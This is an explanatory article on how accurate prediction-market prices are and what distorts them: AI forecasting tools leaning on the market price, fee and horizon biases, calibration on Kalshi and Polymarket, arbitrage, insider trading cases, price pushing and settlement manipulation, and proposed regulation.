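Many AI forecasting tools see the market price, either because someone puts it in the prompt or because a web search finds it. They may then repeat it in the form of an independent opinion. Alur and colleagues tested this on 76 ForecastBench questions that came from forecasting sites, where the price alone had a Brier score of 0.096:

| | Without the price | With the price |
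|---|---|---|
| Model without news search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with news search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Without news, the model would have scored better by copying the market price than by adjusting it. Alur and colleagues point out that the same was true of the best overall system in the original ForecastBench study, which was given the price and scored 0.109 on these questions. With news, the model beat the price even when it wasn't given the price, so it was doing more than repeating it. However, some of these questions came from sites that don't use real money, and their prices may be easier to beat than Kalshi's.

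*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) simulates markets with different levels of AI use and measures the value of a price by how much it reduces a forecaster's error. The price reduced error by 0.013 for the model without news and by 0.010 for the model with it, so the price kept most of its value even when the model had already searched the news.

A forecasting tool that uses the market price as an input can mislead someone who treats its forecast as independent evidence. If the price implies a 50% chance and the tool forecasts 52%, the tool may have added almost no information, yet its forecast seems to confirm the price.

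When traders' forecasting tools take the market price into account, the main effect on the market is that errors become harder to correct. Suppose a careless bet pushes a contract worth 50 cents up to 54. A trader whose tool ignores the price and estimates 50% sees an edge of 4 cents on No. If the tool averages its own estimate with the price, the estimate becomes 52% and the edge falls to 2 cents. On Kalshi, a taker near 50 cents pays about 1.7 cents in fees and perhaps another cent for half the spread, so only the trader with the independent estimate still has a reason to bet against the error.

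## How accurate the prices are

A price can differ from the probability traders would give if asked, even when nobody bets carelessly. It can also match what traders believe and still be wrong. Accuracy studies mostly measure both kinds of error together, by comparing prices with outcomes.

### When sensible traders set a misleading price

When traders are Kelly bettors, the market price equals the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth. Manski's 2006 argument is about traders who care only about average profit. They stake everything on Yes if their probability is above the price, and everything on No if it is below. At a price of 70 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 71% makes the same bet as someone who is certain.

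Suppose these traders' money is spread evenly over forecasts from 60% to 80%, so the average forecast is 70%. The price settles at 66.7 cents, because that is where the Yes and No orders match. Two-thirds of the money belongs to traders with higher forecasts, who get 1.5 Yes contracts for each dollar. The other third buys No at 33.3 cents and gets 3 contracts for each dollar. If the forecasts ran from 50% to 90%, the average would still be 70%, but the price would be 64.3 cents. The more these traders disagree, the closer the price is to 50 cents.

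The share of the money bet on Yes always equals the price. A price of 70 cents therefore shows only that the people who bet 70% of the money have forecasts above 70% and the rest have forecasts below it. The average forecast could be as low as 49% or as high as 91%. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) gives Manski's general limits for a price *p* as *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

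Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in the same year that prices remain informative under reasonable assumptions about how people treat risk. With logarithmic utility, which produces Kelly bets, the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief. Whelan cites a 2017 proof that, within a standard family of risk preferences, only logarithmic utility guarantees this. But the largest gaps between the price and the average require unusual beliefs. For the average to be 49% at a price of 70 cents, nearly everyone on the Yes side must think the chance is barely above 70%, and everyone else must be sure of No. In the first example above, where forecasts differed by up to 20 points, the price was off by about 3 points.

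### Fees and waiting

In Whelan's model, prices are accurate without fees because traders have logarithmic utility and their forecasts lie evenly on both sides of the true chance. A fee of 1 cent per contract drives out anyone whose forecast is within a cent of the price, and these traders have the most accurate forecasts. Most prices barely change, because the remaining traders' errors still cancel out, but the least likely outcomes are priced about 15% below their true chance. Kalshi's formula charges less on cheap contracts, which reduces the largest gap to about 3%, so a contract with a 5% chance would cost at least 4.85 cents.

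Fees push prices slightly away from 50%. Buyers of long shots still do worst, because the fee is large relative to their stake. In Whelan's simulations, these buyers lost up to 25% of their money with a flat fee and under 4% with Kalshi's fee.

A distant settlement date pulls prices the other way, toward 50 cents. Suppose everyone knows that an event a year away has a 5% chance, and a savings account pays 4%. A No contract will return 95 cents on average, so it is worth buying today only below 91.3 cents. Nobody therefore has a reason to bet against Yes until its price exceeds 8.7 cents. By the same calculation, Yes is worth buying only below 4.8 cents. The price can stay anywhere between 4.8 and 8.7 cents, and most of that range is above 5 cents. For an event with a 95% chance, most of the range is below 95 cents. The economist Werner Antweiler made a similar argument in 2012.

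How much a distant settlement date biases prices is disputed. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, and found that prices were reasonably well calibrated near settlement but too close to 50% long before it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* puts their estimate of the bias at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. It tests the effect of waiting alone in simulated markets, where AI traders get the same information whether settlement is four days or two years away. The longer wait added a bias of only 0.72 percentage points. Paying interest on open positions removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy, and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

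Either the wait for a payout explains little of the Intrade bias, or tying up imaginary money affects language models' trades less than tying up their own money affects people's trades. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions only since October 2024, so few of its long-dated contracts have both earned interest and settled.

### Long shots and favourites

Racetrack bettors lose a larger share of their money on long shots than on favourites. Long shots cost too much and favourites too little, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Proposed causes include bettors' taste for risk, their tendency to overrate small chances, disagreement among them, and fees.

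The average bias on Polymarket is small. In the archive that Qin and Yang assembled, the average payout in every ten-cent price range was within a cent of the average price. Contracts priced below 10 cents cost 5.2 cents on average and paid out 0.23 cents less, a loss of about 4% of the stake. Contracts priced between 80 and 90 cents paid out almost a cent more than they cost, a gain of about 1%.

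### Calibration in 353 million trades

An average over all subjects can conceal larger errors in opposite directions. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes by subject and by time left, using 353 million trades in about 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le fitted the equation

actual odds = *A* × (odds implied by the price)^*b*

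The constant *A* measures any general tendency for Yes to happen more or less often than its price implies. If *A* is 1, a slope *b* of 1 means that prices are calibrated, a higher slope means that they are too close to 50%, and a lower slope means that they are too extreme.

A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3. The table uses Le's slopes for Kalshi to calculate how often an event priced at 70 cents would have happened, taking *A* as 1:

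| Subject | 3–6 hours before close | 2–7 days before close | More than a month before close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 68% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 65% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 70% | 71% | 69% |

More than a month ahead, prices on most subjects were too close to 50%, which fits the argument about waiting. In the final week, prices on politics differed noticeably from those on other subjects. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, and Le suggests this is because traders overreact to forecasts of storms or heat.

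The pattern doesn't depend on the equation. Le also fitted a curve that assumes only that higher-priced contracts win at least as often as lower-priced ones. On that curve, a 75-cent price corresponded to a win rate of 89% in politics, 78% in sports and 69% in weather.

Despite their poor calibration, political prices had the best (lowest) Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119 against 0.185 for sports, because they were better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Political prices tended to be too close to 50%, and this miscalibration accounted for 0.024 of their score. On every other subject, miscalibration accounted for 0.001 or less.

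Prices in large political trades on Kalshi were further off than prices in small ones. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. The biggest traders may still be the best informed, because each trade has a buyer and a seller, and the price alone doesn't show which knew more. On Polymarket, the difference between large and small trades was too uncertain to rely on.

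### Reading a 70% political price

Le estimates a slope of 1.83 for Kalshi's political contracts two to seven days before they close, which adjusts a price of 70% to about 83% and a price of 30% to about 17%. Political prices need adjusting in that direction, but probably by less.

Millions of trades can depend on a few events, which is one reason for caution. Kalshi's political trades covered only 850 events in this analysis, and all the trades on one contract depend on the same outcome. Allowing for this widened the margins of error roughly 50 times, and Le attributes about half of the variation in the slopes to noise. Contracts on the Electoral College had some of the highest slopes. Kalshi's prices favoured Trump from October 2024, when it first listed its election contracts, and his win made favourites look too cheap. But contracts on governors and on the mayor of New York show the same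 pattern, so one election can't explain all of it.

Polymarket provides a partial check. Its political slope averaged 1.45, which means a price of 70% corresponds to a probability of 77%. The two exchanges' results differ for prices more than a month ahead, where Polymarket's slope is 1.08 and a price of 70% corresponds to a probability of only 71%.

The full correction would also imply that traders could profit very easily. Someone who paid 70 cents for a contract worth 83 would make nearly 19% on average within a week, before fees. If traders notice the pattern, their purchases should shrink it, and Le leaves open whether it will last. It seems reasonable to read a 70% price in the final week as a chance between 75% and 80%.

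The cause is unknown. The wait for payment can't explain an error in the final week, because a week's interest at 4% a year is less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Fees push prices the other way. Le suggests that political traders hold strong and opposing convictions, which would fit Manski's argument. Forecasts spread evenly from about 60% to 95% average 77%, but they would produce a price of 70 cents if traders cared only about average profit.

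### Markets against polls and forecasting teams

Across five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, the Iowa market was closer to the result than 74% of 964 polls. This is an easy test for a market, because a poll measures how people would vote on the day it is taken and doesn't forecast the result. Statistical models that turn polls into forecasts are a harder test. Crane and Strumpf found in 2024 that Kalshi did better than those models on the presidency and worse on House districts.

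The most careful comparisons come from a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Some participants traded in markets, while others took part in "prediction polls", where they stated probabilities that the organisers combined.

The polls' accuracy depended heavily on how the organisers combined the forecasts. *Crowds Believe in You* cites tournament evidence that market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the forecasters' probabilities. An average can be improved by giving more weight to people with good records, dropping old forecasts, and pushing the result away from 50%. The last step is the same kind of correction as a slope above 1. A 2017 study by Pavel Atanasov and co-authors found that team polls using methods like these beat an order-book market. The polls' advantage was largest when the outcome was months away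 and had nearly disappeared by the last few weeks.

The market's design also affected accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Some forecasters traded through an order book and others through LMSR, Hanson's automated market maker. The LMSR prices were more accurate, especially when a question had few traders or had recently opened.

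In the tournament's last season, the organisers compared an LMSR market with team polls, and the two were too close in accuracy to separate. The choice of forecasters made a much bigger difference. Each season the organisers had picked out the most accurate 2% of forecasters, and in both systems a small crowd of these people beat a crowd of ordinary participants three times as large.

This result shows a limit of accepting any forecasting method. Trading should by itself give the best forecasters more influence, yet selecting them still helped, perhaps because a tournament season has too few questions for them to accumulate enough wealth. A market can at least help identify them, since top traders whom the organisers moved into a poll did as well there as the top poll forecasters. Below the top group, however, market earnings were less consistent from one season to the next than poll scores,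 probably because one large bet can determine a trader's earnings for the whole year.

These participants had all joined a forecasting competition, so the results may not apply to exchanges where most people come to bet on sport.

### Inflation, interest rates and company earnings

Professional forecasters provide a demanding comparison on economic data. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve working paper, set Kalshi's prices against three standard sources:

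| What traders forecast | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline consumer price inflation | Bloomberg's survey of economists | Kalshi more accurate |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | Bloomberg's survey | About equal |
| Unemployment rate | Bloomberg's survey | About equal |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate, 150 days ahead | New York Fed's survey of professionals | About equal |
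| Federal Reserve's interest rate, one day ahead | Interest-rate futures | Kalshi more accurate |

On the day before every Federal Reserve meeting since 2022, Kalshi's prices gave the highest probability to the decision the Fed then made. This is less impressive because the Fed usually signals its decisions in advance, but futures traders had the same signals, and futures prices had larger errors. The inflation result is based on a few dozen monthly releases.

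Kalshi's traders can also read the economists' forecasts before they bet, so when the prices and the survey are equally accurate, the traders may have copied the forecasts. The result on headline inflation suggests that they added something to them.

Prices are also useful to economists because they change within minutes, whereas the New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks. In the summer of 2025, the implied chance of a July rate cut rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell when the June jobs report was stronger than expected. Contracts with different cutoffs also give probabilities across the full range of outcomes, which no market previously did for unemployment, core inflation or growth.

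Company earnings are a newer subject for these exchanges. *Financial Prediction Markets* examines contracts on whether a company will beat an earnings target. The day before the announcement, the contracts traded at 71 cents on average, and 74% paid out. The contract prices also helped explain how share prices moved on the news, even after allowing for analysts' forecasts.

### The largest exchange in 2024

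The most unfavourable evidence concerns the 2024 US election. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets "correctly predicted outcomes better than chance", compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's, although Polymarket was the largest of the three.

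This measure counts only how often the price was on the right side of 50%. Suppose an exchange lists 100 close races, prices every favourite at 67 cents, and 67 of them win. Its prices are perfectly calibrated, but it scores only 67%. If another exchange lists 100 safe seats, prices every favourite at 99 cents, and 93 of them win, it scores 93% even though its favourites were overpriced by 6 cents. The percentages therefore depend on how predictable the questions were as well as how good the prices were.

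The exchanges listed different questions. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered many niche contracts, such as those on a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech. These niche contracts were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang controlled for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy.

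PredictIt was still more accurate than Kalshi and Polymarket, and the mix of questions doesn't explain why. But Crane and Strumpf's Brier scores for the national race put PredictIt behind both. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* found Polymarket better than polls in 2024, particularly in swing states. So there is little support for the general claim that the most prominent exchange is the least accurate, which Nechepurenko (2026) draws from Clinton and Huang's figures in *Price as Focal Point*.

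Clinton and Huang's other findings are harder to dismiss. Prices for the same contract differed between exchanges, and their daily changes were only weakly related. A Harris contract and a Trump contract should together cost about $1, but they did not on 62 of the last 65 days. In principle, anyone could have made a safe profit by trading both. Fees and the bid-ask spread can cancel out the profit from a gap of a cent or two, and moving money between exchanges takes time, so some of these opportunities may not have been worth taking. But they became more common in the last two weeks, when heavier trading should have removed them.

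The national presidential prices also tended to reverse. A rise one day was often followed by a fall soon afterward, which suggests that traders overreacted to news. One exchange's price on a single day may therefore be temporarily wrong, so an average over several days or exchanges should be safer. Aktuğ and Torul found that some exchanges reacted sooner than others, with Polymarket leading over five-minute intervals and Betfair over hourly ones.

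### Does more trading make prices better?

Since research costs money, prices should be more accurate where traders can win more. According to Nechepurenko, an order placed early in the 2024 presidential race moved Polymarket's price more than ten times as far as an order of the same size did near the election. So a careless bet in a market with little trading can cause a large error, and traders earn little by correcting it.

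But the records show only a weak connection between volume and accuracy. Clinton and Huang found that busier markets were no more accurate than quiet ones of the same type. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026), by the head of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts and so competes with these exchanges, covered 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. These were contracts that might help someone make a decision, on subjects such as wars, recessions and tariffs. Higher volume went with better accuracy only for contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total. For shorter ones there was no statistically reliable connection.

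One explanation is that people trade more on contracts they find entertaining. Thousands of casual bettors add money to a contract but may add no information. Over a longer period, informed traders have time to notice errors in the price and bet against them. The contracts in Asterisk's sample became more accurate until early 2025 and have not improved since, although total trading on the exchanges has grown enormously.

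Public-health contracts suggest that prices can be inaccurate when few people trade. In 2021 Kalshi listed weekly contracts on Covid cases and vaccinations, which drew about $8,000 each. One contract, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December, traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and settled Yes. About one in 33 contracts priced at 3% should settle Yes even if the prices are accurate, so this miss alone is weak evidence, but Asterisk reports several large misses among the Covid contracts.

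Qin and Yang found the opposite pattern on Polymarket, where markets with wider spreads had lower Brier scores. They think obscure subjects attract specialists rather than casual bettors. The questions in those markets may also have been easier. A contract that everyone knows will almost certainly fail may attract little trading and have a wide spread relative to its price, but it will still get an excellent Brier score.

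### Will I finish my thesis?

On the play-money exchange Manifold, users often open markets on their own plans, such as going to the gym three times in a week or finishing a draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* examined 6,150 of these markets, which 1,660 people opened between 2022 and 2026. The final prices averaged 49.4%, but 45.0% of the markets settled Yes, a gap of 4.4 points. In markets about outside events, the gap was 0.9 points. Among personal markets with final prices between 20% and 80%, the gap was 9.4 points.

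The excess optimism about people's goals seems to have come from other traders rather than from the people who set the goals, even though psychologists have found that observers usually judge someone's plans more soberly than the person does. The error was absent when the markets opened, nearly always at 50%, and appeared within a day as others traded. It also appeared in markets where the person who set the goal never bet. On the first day, other traders lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points on average, toward the rate at which such events usually happen, but lowered the prices of people's goals by only 0.8 points.

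When the question was about something the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse or an illness, outsiders lowered the price by 6.4 points, and the final prices were about right. The outsiders may have been hoping the person would succeed, or they may have treated a stated goal as evidence that the person would achieve it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The correction came late, and 38% of the price movement toward the eventual outcome came from orders placed by the person the market was about. In markets on outside events, the creators' orders supplied 9%. The person had better information, but also controlled the result and usually decided how the market settled. The typical market had only nine other traders, and nobody had real money at stake, so the error may be larger or smaller on other exchanges.

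Unlike Kalshi's political prices, these prices would not become much more accurate if adjusted with a formula. A correction fitted to older Manifold markets lowered the Brier score of newer ones by only 1.5%, which could be due to chance. The prices were somewhat too high, but the main problem was that they didn't distinguish people who would succeed from those who wouldn't, since strangers had little way of knowing, for example, who was still going to the gym.

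## What the payoff rewards besides forecasting

A Manifold user who bets on finishing their own thesis can profit by knowing how the work is going or by staying up all night to finish it, and the contract pays the same either way. The exchange doesn't check how traders reached a forecast or why they are trading, so people can make money or move prices without forecasting the event better than anyone else. They can exploit prices that contradict one another, trade on secrets, push a price to influence the people who read it, or change the result.

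### Arbitrage

An arbitrage trade combines contracts that together cost less than they are certain to pay. If Yes costs 45 cents and No costs 50, a trader who buys both spends 95 cents and gets $1 back whatever happens.

Traders should almost never be able to buy both Yes and No for less than $1 on an order book like Kalshi's or Polymarket's, because the exchange would already have matched the two offers with each other. Buying both sides normally costs $1 plus the spread. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) reconstructed a week of Polymarket's order books from 308 million messages. The Yes and No sides mirrored each other exactly, apart from 20 isolated glitches in the data feed.

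Events with several outcomes offer more chances for arbitrage, because each outcome has its own order book. Suppose Yes contracts on three candidates cost 50, 30 and 16 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 96 cents, and exactly one will pay $1. If the prices add up to more than $1, the trader can buy No on all three instead, since two of those contracts must pay.

The best-known estimate of these profits comes from Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*. They put the total on Polymarket at about $40 million between April 2024 and April 2025:

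| Contracts traded | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Yes and No on one outcome, bought for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Yes and No on one outcome, sold for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Yes across all the outcomes of an event | $11.7 million |
| No across all the outcomes of an event | $17.3 million |
| Contracts in separate but related markets | $0.1 million |

The ten most successful accounts made about a fifth of the total, and the largest made $2.0 million.

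Much of this profit probably wasn't risk-free. Saguillo and colleagues calculated it from completed trades and treated everything an account bought within about an hour as one transaction. Someone who bought Yes at 40 cents, watched it rise to 60 and then bought No at 40 would count as an arbitrageur. But that 20-cent profit came from the price rising, and the trader could have lost money if it had fallen.

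Gebele and colleagues applied a stricter test, counting only complete sets that a trader assembled within ten minutes and No contracts that a trader bought and converted into cash and other contracts within about ten seconds. They left out Yes-and-No pairs on a single outcome. For the same twelve months they found $291,424, less than 1% of the earlier estimate. Their count misses traders who assembled a set more slowly, so the true figure is probably between the two.

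The remaining opportunities are small. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, checked the order books for 173 basketball games every few seconds and found only seven usable cases within a single market. They found 290 cases between related contracts, such as one on a team winning and one on its opponent losing by no more than a point. The median return was about 1%. In three-quarters of these cases, the order book held only about 15 contracts on average at the right price, enough for a profit of roughly 15 cents.

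Arbitrage can make prices more accurate even if the trader knows nothing about the event. Suppose a trader buys equal numbers of the three candidates' contracts until each price has risen by 1⅓ cents and the total is $1. The sum of the three squared errors then falls slightly, by 3 × 0.0133², or about 0.0005, whoever wins.

How quickly such gaps close depends partly on how soon traders get their money back. Polymarket lets the holder of No contracts on several outcomes exchange them at once for cash and Yes contracts on the remaining outcomes. It offers no such exchange for Yes contracts, so a trader who buys a cheap set of them has to wait for settlement. In a sample from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which Yes contracts were too cheap relative to No contracts, and only 36 in which they were too expensive.

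A trader can also buy Yes on one exchange and No on another. The condition for a profit is again that the pair costs less than $1, including trading costs (Gebele and Matthes, 2026, *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*). This trade carries both information and mistakes from one exchange to the other. It is also riskier than it looks, because the two exchanges might rule differently. If one had decided that Zelensky wore a suit and the other that he didn't, a trader could have lost on both contracts.

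Other traders profit by reacting first. *OpenMarket* (2026), a dataset that matches Polymarket's records with those of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, shows that Polymarket's quotes take a median of 347 milliseconds to follow a large price move on Binance. Someone who trades before the quotes update gains at the expense of whoever posted them. The trade makes the price accurate slightly sooner, but the price would have moved anyway.

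### Inside information

The first insider-trading trial over a prediction market began with jury selection in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. Prosecutors accuse Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, of using classified information to bet on the raid that removed Nicolás Maduro from power in Venezuela. According to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the raid. The indictment alleges that he spent about $33,934 on Yes contracts in 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January, and made about $409,881.

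Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers sought dismissal by arguing that the contracts were not swaps, a type of derivative covered by the Commodity Exchange Act. The attempt failed, but Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that the question remains open for the trial. The defence also plans to argue that few people regarded such bets by military personnel as illegal or improper.

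Other well-timed bets have drawn suspicion. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new Polymarket wallets that made about $1.2 million betting on the US-Israeli strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. One of them placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike.

Mitts and Ofir also tried to measure how common such trading is. They scored Polymarket trades from February 2024 to February 2026 on features such as size, timing and profit, and flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, which together made $143 million. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says the flagged bets won nearly 70% of the time, "well in excess of chance".

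However, a high win rate means little unless it is compared with the rate the prices implied. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, cite a later version of the study in which prices implied that the flagged traders would win 74.35% of the time, and they won 75.03% of the time. The highest-scoring trades made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the others made $52.8 million less. But profit helped determine the score, so the high-scoring trades would look unusually profitable even if nobody had inside information. Mitts and Ofir say that the flagged trades are candidates for investigation, not a count of insiders.

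Gomez-Cram and his co-authors, who identified Polymarket's skilled minority, got a much lower figure. They looked for implausibly good records, suspicious timing and indifference to price, and found 967 likely insiders among 1.72 million accounts. Macey and Enriques report that these accounts made 0.2% of the trades by volume and 1.3% of the profits, and were active in 6% of markets. This method can miss someone who trades on inside information only once.

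Insider trading seems most likely where a small group decides the outcome. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. Of these bets, 14% won, but in markets on military action 52% did. That is above the 35% or less that the prices implied, although many of the bets may have depended on the same few events. Some may also have come from traders who copy suspicious bets they see on the public blockchain.

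Prices alone are a poor way to detect leaks. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to measure how much of each price movement came before the news. Of 12,708 markets where insiders might trade, only 88 could be scored, and only 12 of those scores held up when the assumed time of the news changed slightly.

### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Macey and Enriques argue that there is more reason to tolerate informed trading in prediction markets than in stock markets. Stock markets raise money for companies and hold people's savings, whereas the main social benefit of a prediction market is the forecast. Someone who trades on better information usually improves that forecast. Macey and Enriques would punish people who betray a confidence but let everyone else trade on what they know. Their example is the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, when the price of the eventual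 winner rose from under 2% to over 70% in the hours before the announcement.

Insiders have a reason to keep the price wrong while they buy. The contracts in the suspected Maduro trades cost 7.4 cents each on average, and the buying doesn't seem to have moved the price noticeably. Anyone who read that price as a forecast learned almost nothing from the trades.

Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. In the earlier example, one in five of Bill's trades was with someone who had seen the private poll, and he could buy at 46 cents and sell at 54. If those traders knew the result for certain, he would have to buy at 40 and sell at 60, and the fans' average loss would rise from 4 cents a contract to 10. Some fans would presumably stop trading.

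Macey and Enriques treat this mainly as a loss of entertainment for the people who leave, and as a problem for the exchanges to solve. But they also say that casual traders' losses pay for the research that makes prices accurate. If so, driving those traders away would eventually make the forecasts worse, even on questions where nobody has secret information.

An accurate price can also be harmful. If the Maduro contract had jumped to 70 cents the night before the raid, the price would have been a better forecast, but also a warning to Maduro. Even a trader who barely moves the price is paid for misusing a secret that someone trusted them to keep.

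### Pushing the price

A trader may buy contracts to make an event look more likely. A candidate's supporters, for example, might hope that a higher price will attract donors or discourage opponents. They pay more than the contracts are worth, so on average they lose money unless they can sell before the price falls or gain something outside the market.

Suppose a supporter buys 1,000 contracts at 60 cents when each is worth 50 cents. The supporter loses $100 on average, and whoever sells the contracts gains it. That would pay for the $100 poll that Ann bought in the earlier example. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea modeled this argument in 2009. In their model, a manipulator raises the reward for information, which attracts informed traders and can make the price more accurate. Laboratory experiments and historical attempts to move election markets mostly fit the theory, since other traders discounted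 the manipulation or quickly reversed it.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested it on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they assigned 817 Manifold markets at random to three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, in another they bought No until it had fallen by 5, and in the third they did nothing. They then compared the average prices in the Yes and No groups:

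| Time after the bets | Gap between the Yes and No groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. Because the bets were random, the effect can't reflect anything the researchers knew about the events. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that other traders took the new price as information and adjusted their beliefs toward it. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders and more activity, and on questions also forecast on another site, Metaculus. A smaller experiment with a Manifold currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

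Correcting these prices paid almost nothing, so the experiment doesn't refute the theory. The average market had 27 traders when the researchers bet, and the researchers left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move, worth $2 in charitable donations. Pushing a price from 50% to 55% at that cost means overpaying by about 10 cents, which is too little to attract much research. The results are good evidence about small markets, but in a busy presidential market the same push would cost far more and leave much more profit for whoever corrected it.

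Wash traders fake activity without trying to move the price, perhaps because an exchange has promised rewards for high volume. Macey and Enriques cite an estimate that wash trading made up about a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume.

### Changing the result

A trader's average profit per contract is *t* − *q*, the true chance minus the price. A forecaster tries to estimate *t*, but a trader who can influence the result can change *t*.

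*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, first posted June 2026) reports evidence that traders manipulated the settlement of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. These pay if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. After Polymarket launched them in February, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was largest when the result was close enough for a small price change to decide it. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that some of the orders were meant to affect the settlement price.

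The researchers classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when this late trading went against it. The price had been a good forecast of what would have happened without that trading.

They identified 821 likely manipulators among roughly 243,000 wallets. These wallets made $8.2 million in the suspect windows over two months, while retail traders lost $7.6 million. The wallets were chosen because they had profited in those windows, so some may have belonged to traders who were just lucky. Late trading can also reflect real news, and most of the price movement did not reverse within ten seconds. But the suspected manipulators only broke even in other windows, which is hard to explain if they were just good at predicting Bitcoin.

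A change in the rules provided stronger evidence. In August Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, which from 14 August covered the final 60 seconds, so pushing the price during the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. Dai and colleagues found that the unusual trading on Binance largely disappeared after the change. A group of 921 suspected wallets had made $7.4 million in the suspect windows during the 79 days before the change, and made $8,000 in an equal period afterward. Wallets selected for high profits would probably have earned less later anyway, but that can't explain why trading on Binance changed too.

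Traders can also influence the event they bet on. A tennis player can lose on purpose, a candidate can choose when to withdraw, and a chief executive can decide whether to say a certain word on an earnings call. Macey and Enriques describe a chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange who read out the whole list of words that people had bet on.

Nobody knows how much money traders make this way. Markets on a politician's words or actions tend to be small. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that markets one politician could decide had an average volume of about $80,000, compared with $1.9 million for markets decided by the public, such as elections. Low volume limits how much someone can win, but controlling the result removes most of the risk.

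### What the restrictions cost in accuracy

In early 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket barred candidates from trading on their own races, athletes on their own leagues, and employees on contracts tied to their employers. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, but doesn't require traders to have equal information. US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In June the CFTC proposed a rule on event contracts that listed the misuse of confidential information as one reason to prohibit a contract. By August members of Congress had introduced at least eight bills on the subject.

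Averaging the settlement price barely reduces accuracy, since the contract still forecasts whether Bitcoin will rise. A ban on trading in breach of a duty should also reduce accuracy only slightly on average if the estimate of 967 likely insiders is roughly right, because most of the accuracy comes from people who trade on public information. The ban would reduce accuracy more in the few markets where insiders are active, and much more if it covered all private information. For example, Ann could then no longer trade on a poll she had paid for.

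Barring people from betting on their own actions removes the traders who know most about those actions. In Manifold's markets on personal goals, those traders did much to correct the price, but they could also usually decide the outcome. An exchange that lets them trade for the sake of their information also tempts them to change the outcome to win their bets.

Macey and Enriques would go further and stop exchanges from listing contracts that a trader can materially influence. They compare such contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which courts refuse to enforce because it gives the buyer a reason to want the person dead. Keeping a contract off exchanges also means losing the forecast it would have produced. That matters little for contracts on the words used in an earnings call, but more for contracts on wars, since public probabilities for many conflicts are hard to find elsewhere,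 as Rasooly and Rozzi point out.
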